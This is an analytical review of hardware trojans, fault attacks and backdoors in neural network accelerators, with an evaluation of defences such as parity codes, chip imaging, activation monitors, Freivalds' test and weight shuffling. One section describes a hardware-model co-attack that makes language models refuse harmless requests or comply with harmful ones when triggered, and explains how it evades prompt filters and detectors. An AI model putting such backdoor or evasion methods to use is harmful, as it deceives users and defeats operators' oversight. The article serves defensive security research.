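Two detectors that inspect the network's internal behaviour scored 0.89 to 1.0 against DFBA and 0.47 to 0.51 against HAMLOCK. This is strong evidence that checking the model alone isn't enough. The lower scores against HAMLOCK are to be expected, because without the trojaned chip the edited model gives no wrong answers for a detector to find.

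The other comparisons are weak evidence of how well the split hides HAMLOCK's backdoor once the chip is active, because the detectors also failed to find DFBA, an ordinary backdoor. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which look for signs that a model contains a backdoor, missed both HAMLOCK and DFBA every time. Two further detectors, which need only inputs and outputs, scored between 0.37 and 0.60 on the edited model running on the trojaned chip, and between 0.40 and 0.63 on DFBA.

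Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes the defences as beaten without drawing this distinction. A better detector that tests the model and chip together might still work.

### The split attack on language models

A hardware trojan can make an image classifier give the wrong label just by raising one score. A language model's malicious answer has to be coherent and fit the prompt, and a trojan that produced such answers by itself would need too much circuitry. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the malicious behaviour in edited weights, where ordinary inputs don't activate it. When the trojan detects the trigger, it overwrites a few intermediate values once to activate the behaviour, and the model then generates the malicious answer.

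| Model | Attacker's goal | Success, ordinary chip | Success, trojaned chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refuse harmless requests | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Refuse harmless requests | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Comply with harmful requests | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Comply with harmful requests | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Express dislike of a topic | 3.4% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Express dislike of a topic | 0.5% | 96.7% |
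| Llama 2 7B | Express dislike of a topic | 1.2% | 90.1% |

The trigger can also be a word that the model itself produces while answering. A filter on prompts can't catch this, because the user's prompt contains nothing suspicious. This version made the models refuse in 99.7% and 99.9% of triggered cases. On Qwen2.5-3B, it also raised refusals of ordinary prompts from 10.4% to 17.4%. An operator who compared the device with the same model on trusted hardware would have a fair chance of noticing this increase.

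Detectors also did somewhat better against the active attack on language models. Their scores reached 0.84 in some tests but were inconsistent and sometimes worse than guessing. On GPT-2 XL, one detector scored 0.82 but flagged only 2.1% of the triggered inputs. Amgain and colleagues take this as a failure of detection, though a badly chosen alarm threshold may partly explain it. A score of 0.82 means the detector usually ranks triggered inputs as more suspicious than clean ones, so a lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

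Both papers concern custom accelerators for small devices, where one supplier may prepare the model and the hardware together. HAMLOCK excludes commercial GPUs. A GPU maker could in principle add similar circuits, but it usually doesn't know where on the chip a customer's software will compute a particular neuron.

### Testing a finished chip

Ordinary testing, which feeds the chip inputs and checks its outputs, can miss these trojans. The trojan in *Evil from Within* has no replacement weights until somebody programs it, so before then even an image with the right pattern gives a correct answer. HAMLOCK can require two patterns at once. In one test, neither pattern had any effect alone, but the attack succeeded 100% of the time when both were present. Amgain and colleagues also describe triggers that wait for a set number of inputs, which could easily be more than a test uses.

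Testers can also measure a chip's power use or timing and look for the trace of extra circuitry. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), such measurements typically find only trojans that are no more than a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the whole design. Amgain and colleagues estimated the size of their three-neuron trojan for three image accelerators, using standard chip design software:

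| Accelerator | Trojan's share of the area | Added power |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 in 950 | 3.39% |
| LeNet | 1 in 1,600 | 0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | 1 in 28,000 | 0.01% |

By this old rule of thumb, measurements might find the trojan in the two smaller accelerators but not in the one for ResNet-18. They might also find the trojan in *Evil from Within*, at 0.24% or about 1 in 400. These estimates are optimistic, because the accelerator may be a small part of a larger chip and the tester may have no clean chip for comparison.

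Amgain and colleagues call the trojan "undetectable" in the abstract of the USENIX Security version of *HAMLOCK* (2026), but they didn't run any hardware tests for that paper. They argue that logic testing would have to search too many inputs, and that normal variation between chips would hide the extra power use. This is plausible for the ResNet-18 accelerator but less so for an increase of 3.39%. For the language-model paper, they ran tools that search a chip's design files for suspicious structures, and report that the trojan evaded them.

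### Inspecting a chip under the microscope

Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of both papers, told Help Net Security that an effective defence would include checking the manufactured silicon for even very small malicious additions. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice. An inspector would have to photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit from the images, and recognise a malicious part in an unfamiliar design.

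The task is much easier with a trusted layout for comparison. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 experiment in which Puschner, Christof Paar (also an author of *Evil from Within*) and colleagues compared thousands of images of four chips with their design files. The chips had not been tampered with, so the team created 40 differences by changing the design files. An algorithm found 37 of them, including every change in the 90, 65 and 40-nanometre chips, and missed three in the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells (the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip).

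Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images with a better method and found all the changes. They also found that an attacker could have chosen changes that were harder to detect. Every chip's cell library contained cells with different functions that looked identical or nearly identical in the images. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. Look-alike pairs were most common at 28 nanometres, and current datacentre chips use much finer technology than that.

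To test the danger, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small processor by swapping only cells that look alike. It gives an attacker higher access rights, and this kind of imaging can't reveal it. Sharper images of the same features might not help if the cells have the same visible layout. Designers can avoid the problem with little overhead by not using such cells in sensitive chips.

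Swapping cells is more limited tampering than adding a trojan that replaces weights, though. The trojan in *Evil from Within* needs new circuits to store values and compare addresses, and a careful comparison with a clean layout should reveal them. Imaging is a promising defence if the designer is honest and the tampering happens at the factory. If the designer or a supplier of circuit blocks added the trojan, the layout contains it too, so images of the chip match the layout.

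Imaging also destroys the chip, so an inspector can check only a sample. A clean sample is good evidence about other chips from the same production masks, but it can't rule out that somebody substituted a different chip later. Some trojans alter only the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, and leave the visible layout unchanged. Special imaging can make doping visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

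Designers can instead add a circuit that checks for tampering while the chip runs. But according to the 2015 paper on countermeasures, whoever alters the chip during manufacture can also alter this circuit so that it never raises an alarm.

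## Checks that reach inside the chip

Injected faults and hardware trojans can leave the weights in DRAM untouched, in which case a hash check there won't detect them. Other defences check the weights after they leave DRAM, detect the disturbance that causes a fault, monitor the network's behaviour, or test the arithmetic. An owner can also compare the chip's outputs with those of other hardware, or shuffle the weights so that a trojan can't locate its targets.

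### Parity between the weight memory and the multipliers

*SANAI*, the hidden-parity scheme that Rahaman and colleagues published in November 2026, checks weights between the on-chip weight memory and the multipliers. It works on blocks of sixteen 8-bit weights. A BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, produces 14 parity bits from the block's 112 data bits, which are the upper seven bits of each weight. Before deployment, the owner writes the parity bits into the lowest bits of the first 14 weights. This changes a weight by at most one step and takes no extra memory, whereas storing the parity separately would add 10.94%.

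The checker recomputes the parity as the weights stream past. Any two valid blocks differ in at least five of the 126 bits the code covers, so the checker always detects one to four flips among them. In simulation, Rahaman and colleagues flipped one bit per block in 8,774 blocks and repeated this for each of the eight bit positions. They also tested a second design, which adds up the 16 weights with secret signs and hides one bit of the result.

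| Flipped bit | Parity in the lowest bits | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|
| Most significant | 100% | 0% |
| Second-highest | 100% | 100% |
| Third-highest | 100% | 50.4% |
| Fourth-highest | 100% | 23.4% |
| Lowest | 100% | 1.4% |

The signed sum is close to RADAR's optional third bit. It records whether the sum, rounded to a multiple of 64, is an odd or even multiple. Flipping the MSB changes the sum by 128, which is two multiples of 64, so the recorded bit stays the same. Rahaman and colleagues therefore recommend the parity design. Their claim that it catches every single-bit flip is slightly too strong, because the code doesn't cover the lowest bits of the last two weights in each block. A flip there changes a weight by only one step.

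The parity checker added 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, without stalling the multipliers. The delay on the chip's slowest signal path rose from 30.38 to 31.14 nanoseconds, which would lower the top clock speed by about 2%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to the design software and expect to recover the lost speed.

These figures come from a small accelerator that reads one weight per clock cycle. The checker could run at about 790 MHz, so it would take about 6,100 checkers to match the 4.8 terabytes per second that an H200 reads from its memory. They would cover 35 square millimetres in the 45-nanometre process used in the tests. A modern process would shrink that area considerably, but a GPU also reuses weights from its on-chip memory, so the traffic next to the multipliers is higher than the traffic from DRAM.

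### Why SANAI's key doesn't stop forgery

The owner XORs each parity bit with a bit from a secret stream, and the checker removes the stream. Rahaman and colleagues argue that nobody can forge the parity without this secret, but an attacker who can flip chosen bits can. In a BCH code, flipping a particular data bit always flips the same parity bits, whatever the weights are. The attacker can work out from the published code which parity bits depend on a weight's MSB, then flip the MSB and those parity bits. The secret stream doesn't change which bits have to flip, just as counter-mode encryption doesn't protect a weight from a targeted flip.

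An attacker limited to Rowhammer would need at least five particular weak cells within 16 bytes, which is very unlikely even on the most vulnerable GPUs. But SANAI's hardware threat model also includes compromised software that can write to the weight storage, and such software could easily forge the parity. A trojan like the one in *Evil from Within* could too, because it replaces whole 16-byte lines, the size of a SANAI block, and its owner could give each altered line matching parity. A SHA-256 circuit in the same place, like the one Zhang and colleagues built, would resist forgery but needs far more storage.

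The check rarely misses accidental or imprecise damage. A fault that scrambles a whole block leaves valid parity only about once in 16,384 (2¹⁴) times. In the Deep-Dup example, duplicating a weight turned −3 into 90, which changed five bits. The guarantee covers only up to four, but the check would still very probably catch the change.

No version of this check covers the multiplier array, where a glitch can still corrupt the register that holds the weight, the product, or the running sum.

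The repair software uses a separate, stronger code hidden elsewhere in the weights. After progressive bit search flipped 500 bits, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.1%, and the software restored it to 94.9%. On ImageNet, the same network's accuracy stayed at 1.5%, because the code covered only a tenth of the weights and the attack had also damaged others. The software repairs the stored copy, so it has nothing to correct if the error occurred on the way to the multipliers.

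### A cipher engine as a fault sensor

Glitches and electromagnetic pulses usually disturb a large part of a chip, so a circuit near the multipliers can detect an attack on them. In *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, Maji, Lee and colleagues describe a chip they built that uses its encryption engine this way. The engine runs a small cipher called Craft alongside the network. One wrong bit inside a cipher quickly scrambles the rest, so errors are easy to detect.

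According to Lee and colleagues, the engine repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a value, which should return to its starting point after a fixed number of cycles. If it doesn't, something has disturbed the chip, and the computation can stop. The original paper describes a slightly different test, in which the engine keeps a parity bit for every four bits of the cipher's state and checks each parity bit against its four bits as it runs.

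Maji and colleagues used a commercial probe to apply electromagnetic pulses at the spot where the unprotected chip was most vulnerable. They made 100,000 attempts each to corrupt the model, the inputs and the computation, and the chip detected every one. Lee and colleagues report that the chip also detected all of 3 million clock glitches. The original paper doesn't include the glitch results, but a later journal version, *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, also covers clock glitches. With no misses in 3 million trials, the true miss rate for glitches of the same kind is very probably below one in a million.

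The protections enlarged the chip by 5.9% and raised the energy for each multiply-and-add by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules. That energy increase is large for the smart cards that Maji and colleagues have in mind. The chip has only 16 processing units. A larger array could share one engine among more units, so the relative overhead would probably fall.

The same engine also decrypts weights and checks their parity as they arrive from DRAM. Each encrypted piece contains the same bit position from 64 weights, so tampering with one piece scrambles that bit in all 64. The group then has about a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of passing its parity checks, compared with 1 in 65,536 for a cipher that encrypts sixteen whole weights at a time.

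However, the cipher engine detects only faults that reach it. It would be hard to hit a small chip's multipliers with the 4-millimetre-wide probe without also hitting the engine, but a laser can hit a single register. Lee and colleagues name such precisely aimed faults as the method's main limitation.

Timing could be another weakness in other designs. A voltage dip that makes a slow multiplier miss the clock tick may still leave a faster cipher circuit, used as the sensor, enough time to finish. The sensor would have to be at least as sensitive to timing as the circuits it guards. A hardware trojan doesn't disturb the clock or the power supply in this way, so the sensor can't detect it.

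### Monitoring activations

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman et al., October 2026) checks activations for the effects of tampering. Counters in the accelerator record statistics for each layer, such as the activations' spread, the share near zero, and the drift from a stored profile of the clean network. A small classifier then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal.

Activations depend on the weights the chip actually used and on its arithmetic. In principle, the monitor could therefore notice a fault in a buffer or multiplier that no check of the weights would find. The tests covered only flipped weights, though, and the results depended strongly on the bit. These are the figures for 32-bit floating-point weights:

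| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 1–2% | 2–3% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5–7% | 5% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 15–20% | 10–15% |

Missing a flipped fraction bit usually matters little, because the flip barely changes the weight. Detection rates were lower for some language models, at 82.4% for Llama 3.2 1B and 74% for BERT-Large. An attacker who knew the design and chose flips that disturbed the statistics as little as possible escaped detection in up to 5.8% of cases.

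False alarms are a bigger problem, since a hash check doesn't raise any when the weights are unchanged. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 4% of clean runs, rates close to several reported results. If one run in 1,000 is under attack, only about one alarm in 43 is real. An operator couldn't shut down a service at every alarm, but could respond by hashing the weights again or repeating the computation.

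The accuracy figures may also be too high for a real chip. Rahaman and colleagues measured them in software on an RTX A6000, using three large classifiers together. The chip would contain a much smaller neural network trained to imitate those classifiers, and the paper doesn't report that network's accuracy separately. Their ranking also places the loss among the most useful signals, but a deployed chip can't compute the loss because it doesn't have the correct answer.

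The estimated hardware overhead for the smaller network is less than 4% in area, about 3% in energy, and about 10% in running time. Using only 20 counters reduces the extra running time to 6.3%, with 93.6% detection accuracy. The overhead doesn't rise with the number of bit flips, whereas an error-correcting code needs more parity bits to correct more flips.

BARE-AI also tries to repair the network by setting extreme weights in suspicious layers to the layer's average. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to its original 69.8%. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack.

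If a backdoor stays inactive on ordinary inputs, the monitor cannot detect it until the trigger appears. Even then, the change may be too small to detect, as with the trojan in HAMLOCK, which raises one score at the end of the computation.

### Column sums

Checking the arithmetic directly avoids the question of what normal behaviour looks like. Most of a network's work consists of matrix multiplications, and a verifier can check those with much less work than repeating them. Take a layer with four weights, W, and two rows of inputs, X. A semicolon separates the rows:

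X = [1, 2; 3, 1]

W = [5, −3; 12, 20]

Y = XW = [29, 37; 27, 11]

The columns of X add up to 4 and 3. Multiplying these sums by W gives 4·5 + 3·12 = 56 and 4·(−3) + 3·20 = 48. The columns of Y must add up to the same numbers, and they do, since 29 + 27 = 56 and 37 + 11 = 48. The table shows what happens when something goes wrong.

| Event | Column sums of Y | Expected, using the chip's weights | Expected, using a trusted copy |
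|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 56, 48 | 56, 48 | 56, 48 |
| An adder returns 165 instead of 37 | 56, 176 | 56, 48 | 56, 48 |
| The chip uses −123 instead of 5 | −456, 48 | −456, 48 | 56, 48 |

Either version catches the faulty adder, but only the trusted copy reveals the altered weight. Errors can also cancel, so if one entry in a column is 128 too high and another is 128 too low, the column sum stays correct.

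The check saves more work when the input has more rows. With 1,000 rows, it needs about a thousandth of the multiplications in the full product. When a language model generates text for a single user, the input has only one row, so the check repeats the entire product.

The row-sum check avoids this, because the verifier can add up the rows of W in advance. Here the sums are 2 and 32. Multiplying X by them gives 66 and 38, the row sums of Y. But an attacker who changes 5 to −123 and −3 to 125 leaves the first sum at 2. The same pair of flips also evades RADAR when it has no mask.

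### Freivalds' random test

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed a remedy in 1977. The verifier multiplies each column by a random number before adding the columns up. If r is the list of random numbers, the test is whether

Yr = X(Wr)

The brackets matter for speed. Multiplying W by r first gives a single column of numbers, so the verifier never has to multiply two full matrices. With the altered weights −123 and 125, the chip returns Y = [−99, 165; −357, 395]. If the verifier uses a trusted copy of W and each random number is 0 or 1, there are four equally likely cases:

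| r | Yr from the chip | X(Wr) from the trusted copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 66, 38 | 66, 38 | Missed |
| 1, 0 | −99, −357 | 29, 27 | Caught |
| 0, 1 | 165, 395 | 37, 11 | Caught |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Missed |

The first row is the ordinary row-sum check. For any wrong product, at most half of the possible lists r give a match, so 20 independent tests all miss the error with a probability of at most about one in a million. A single test can do as well if the random numbers come from a wide enough range. If each number can take R values, the chance of a miss is at most 1/R. Unlike the row-sum check, random tests give these guarantees for any pattern of errors, provided the attacker can't predict r.

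The verifier still needs the owner's weights for this test. If it takes W from the chip, or fetches it through a load path that a trojan controls, then r = (1, 0) gives Wr = (−123, 12) and X(Wr) = (−99, −357), which matches the chip's answer. The test then shows that the chip multiplied correctly, but not that it used the owner's weights.

For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights and 1,000 input rows, the product takes about 16.8 billion multiplications, and the test takes about 25 million, or 0.15% as many. For a single row, the verifier can choose r in advance, compute Wr once from the clean weights, and keep both secret. Each later test needs 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. For Llama 3 70B, the stored values of Wr would take about 25 megabytes at four bytes each.

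A separate verifier also has to receive the intermediate results and compute or check the steps between the multiplications. For that model, the outputs of the weight matrices come to about 27 megabytes per word fragment. Checking can still be worthwhile. In *Slalom* (2019), Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh had a protected CPU program send matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU and check the results with Freivalds' test. Several image classifiers ran 6 to 20 times faster this way than on the protected CPU alone, though running everything on an unchecked GPU would be faster still.

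Integer arithmetic suits the test because the two sides must match exactly, without the tolerance that floating-point rounding requires.

With a trusted copy, the test would expose the trojan in *Evil from Within* even without the trigger pattern. The 30 replaced weights change the raw scores whenever they multiply a nonzero value, even if the predicted traffic sign stays the same. But the test doesn't cover the steps after the last multiplication, so the verifier has to do those itself. During those steps, a clock glitch can make the chip skip the winning class, and HAMLOCK's circuit raises the attacker's chosen score.

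A chip can also check its arithmetic by repeating some of it. Lee and colleagues describe a design in which one spare processing unit repeats the calculations of each of the others in turn. If the two results differ, one of the units has a fault or a trojan. Both units receive the same weights, so the comparison misses a weight that changed before reaching them. It also misses a brief fault in any unit that the spare isn't checking at that moment.

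### Chips and services that prove their results

A verifiable chip helps to prove that its answers are right. Lee and colleagues describe SafeTPU, a 2020 design for neural networks. It uses an interactive proof, in which a verifier sends random questions and checks that the answers are consistent with each other.

For a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, such a proof takes 12 rounds. In each round, the chip sends a few numbers and the verifier replies with a random one. If any entry of the product is wrong, the chip can keep its answers consistent only by guessing the verifier's next number, which is practically impossible. At the end, the verifier has to calculate one weighted sum of all the weights from its own copy, for the same reason as in Freivalds' test.

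SafeTPU also checks the steps between multiplications, so it would almost certainly detect a trojan that changes the output, wherever in the computation it sits. It saves work by skipping zeros and reusing the chip's existing convolution circuits, but Lee and colleagues note that the proof still adds overhead to the original design. SafeTPU can't detect a trojan that leaks data or drains the battery while returning correct answers.

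Other systems produce a proof that anyone can check later without seeing the weights. The owner publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the owner to one set of weights. The proof shows that a given output came from those weights and the agreed program. Unlike a golden signature, the proof covers the computation as well as the stored data. Neither can reveal weights that somebody altered before the commitment or signature was made.

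The overhead is much higher than for Freivalds' test. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved the entire inference of a 13-billion-weight language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A data-centre GPU can run the same inference in about a second, so the proof takes several hundred times as long. That might be acceptable for auditing an occasional important answer, but not for every message in a chat service.

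### Comparing outputs with a software run

An owner who can't change the chip can run the same quantised model in software on a trusted processor and compare the outputs. Warnecke and colleagues suggest this in *Evil from Within*, but say it takes many comparisons. They add that a difference in outputs doesn't reveal the backdoor or its trigger, and that good methods for testing hardware and software together in this way don't yet exist.

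The number of comparisons needed depends on which outputs the owner compares. The trojan left accuracy at about 94%, so comparing only the predicted signs would rarely reveal a difference. Comparing the scores behind the predictions would reveal more, because integer arithmetic should give identical results on both machines. In SANAI's simulations, the accelerator's final scores matched the reference bit for bit on all 100 images. If an exact match is expected, a few ordinary photographs might be enough to expose 30 replaced weights.

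HAMLOCK would be harder to find this way, because its circuit changes nothing until its trigger pattern appears. The owner would have to check an input that contains the trigger. Checking every input means running the whole network in software, which makes the accelerator pointless. On the Jetson board used to test HASHTAG, the CPU took about 100 times as long as the GPU to run ResNet-18. Checking one input in 1,000 would keep the CPU busy for about a tenth of the GPU's running time, but it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a trigger that appears once.

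### Shuffling the weights

Warnecke and colleagues also suggest changing the order of the weights before sending them to the chip. Their trojan finds its targets by memory address and position, so after a shuffle it would replace the wrong weights.

The owner can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the network's answers. If neuron 1 trades places with neuron 900, the weights into and out of each neuron move with it, so every sum contains the same products in a different order. The owner can shuffle the output classes too and put the scores back in their original order afterwards. Shuffling should also hinder HAMLOCK, which has to monitor particular neurons and raise a particular score.

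The order of the weights has to stay secret and change regularly, for example at every restart. The attacker described by Warnecke and colleagues copies the model from a finished device and could see a fixed shuffle in that copy. A trusted processor should do the shuffling, because the suspect chip would otherwise learn the new order. The processor also has to check the weights against their golden signature before it moves them, because reordering them changes a hash computed over a whole layer.

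A trojan with more circuitry might recognise its targets by their values instead of their addresses. Lee and colleagues describe a related defence that scrambles the input image to hide trigger patterns, but it likewise fails against a trigger that responds only to a particular value. Even when shuffling works, it only prevents the attack, as Warnecke and colleagues point out. It doesn't reveal the trojan, so the owner won't know that the chip needs replacing.
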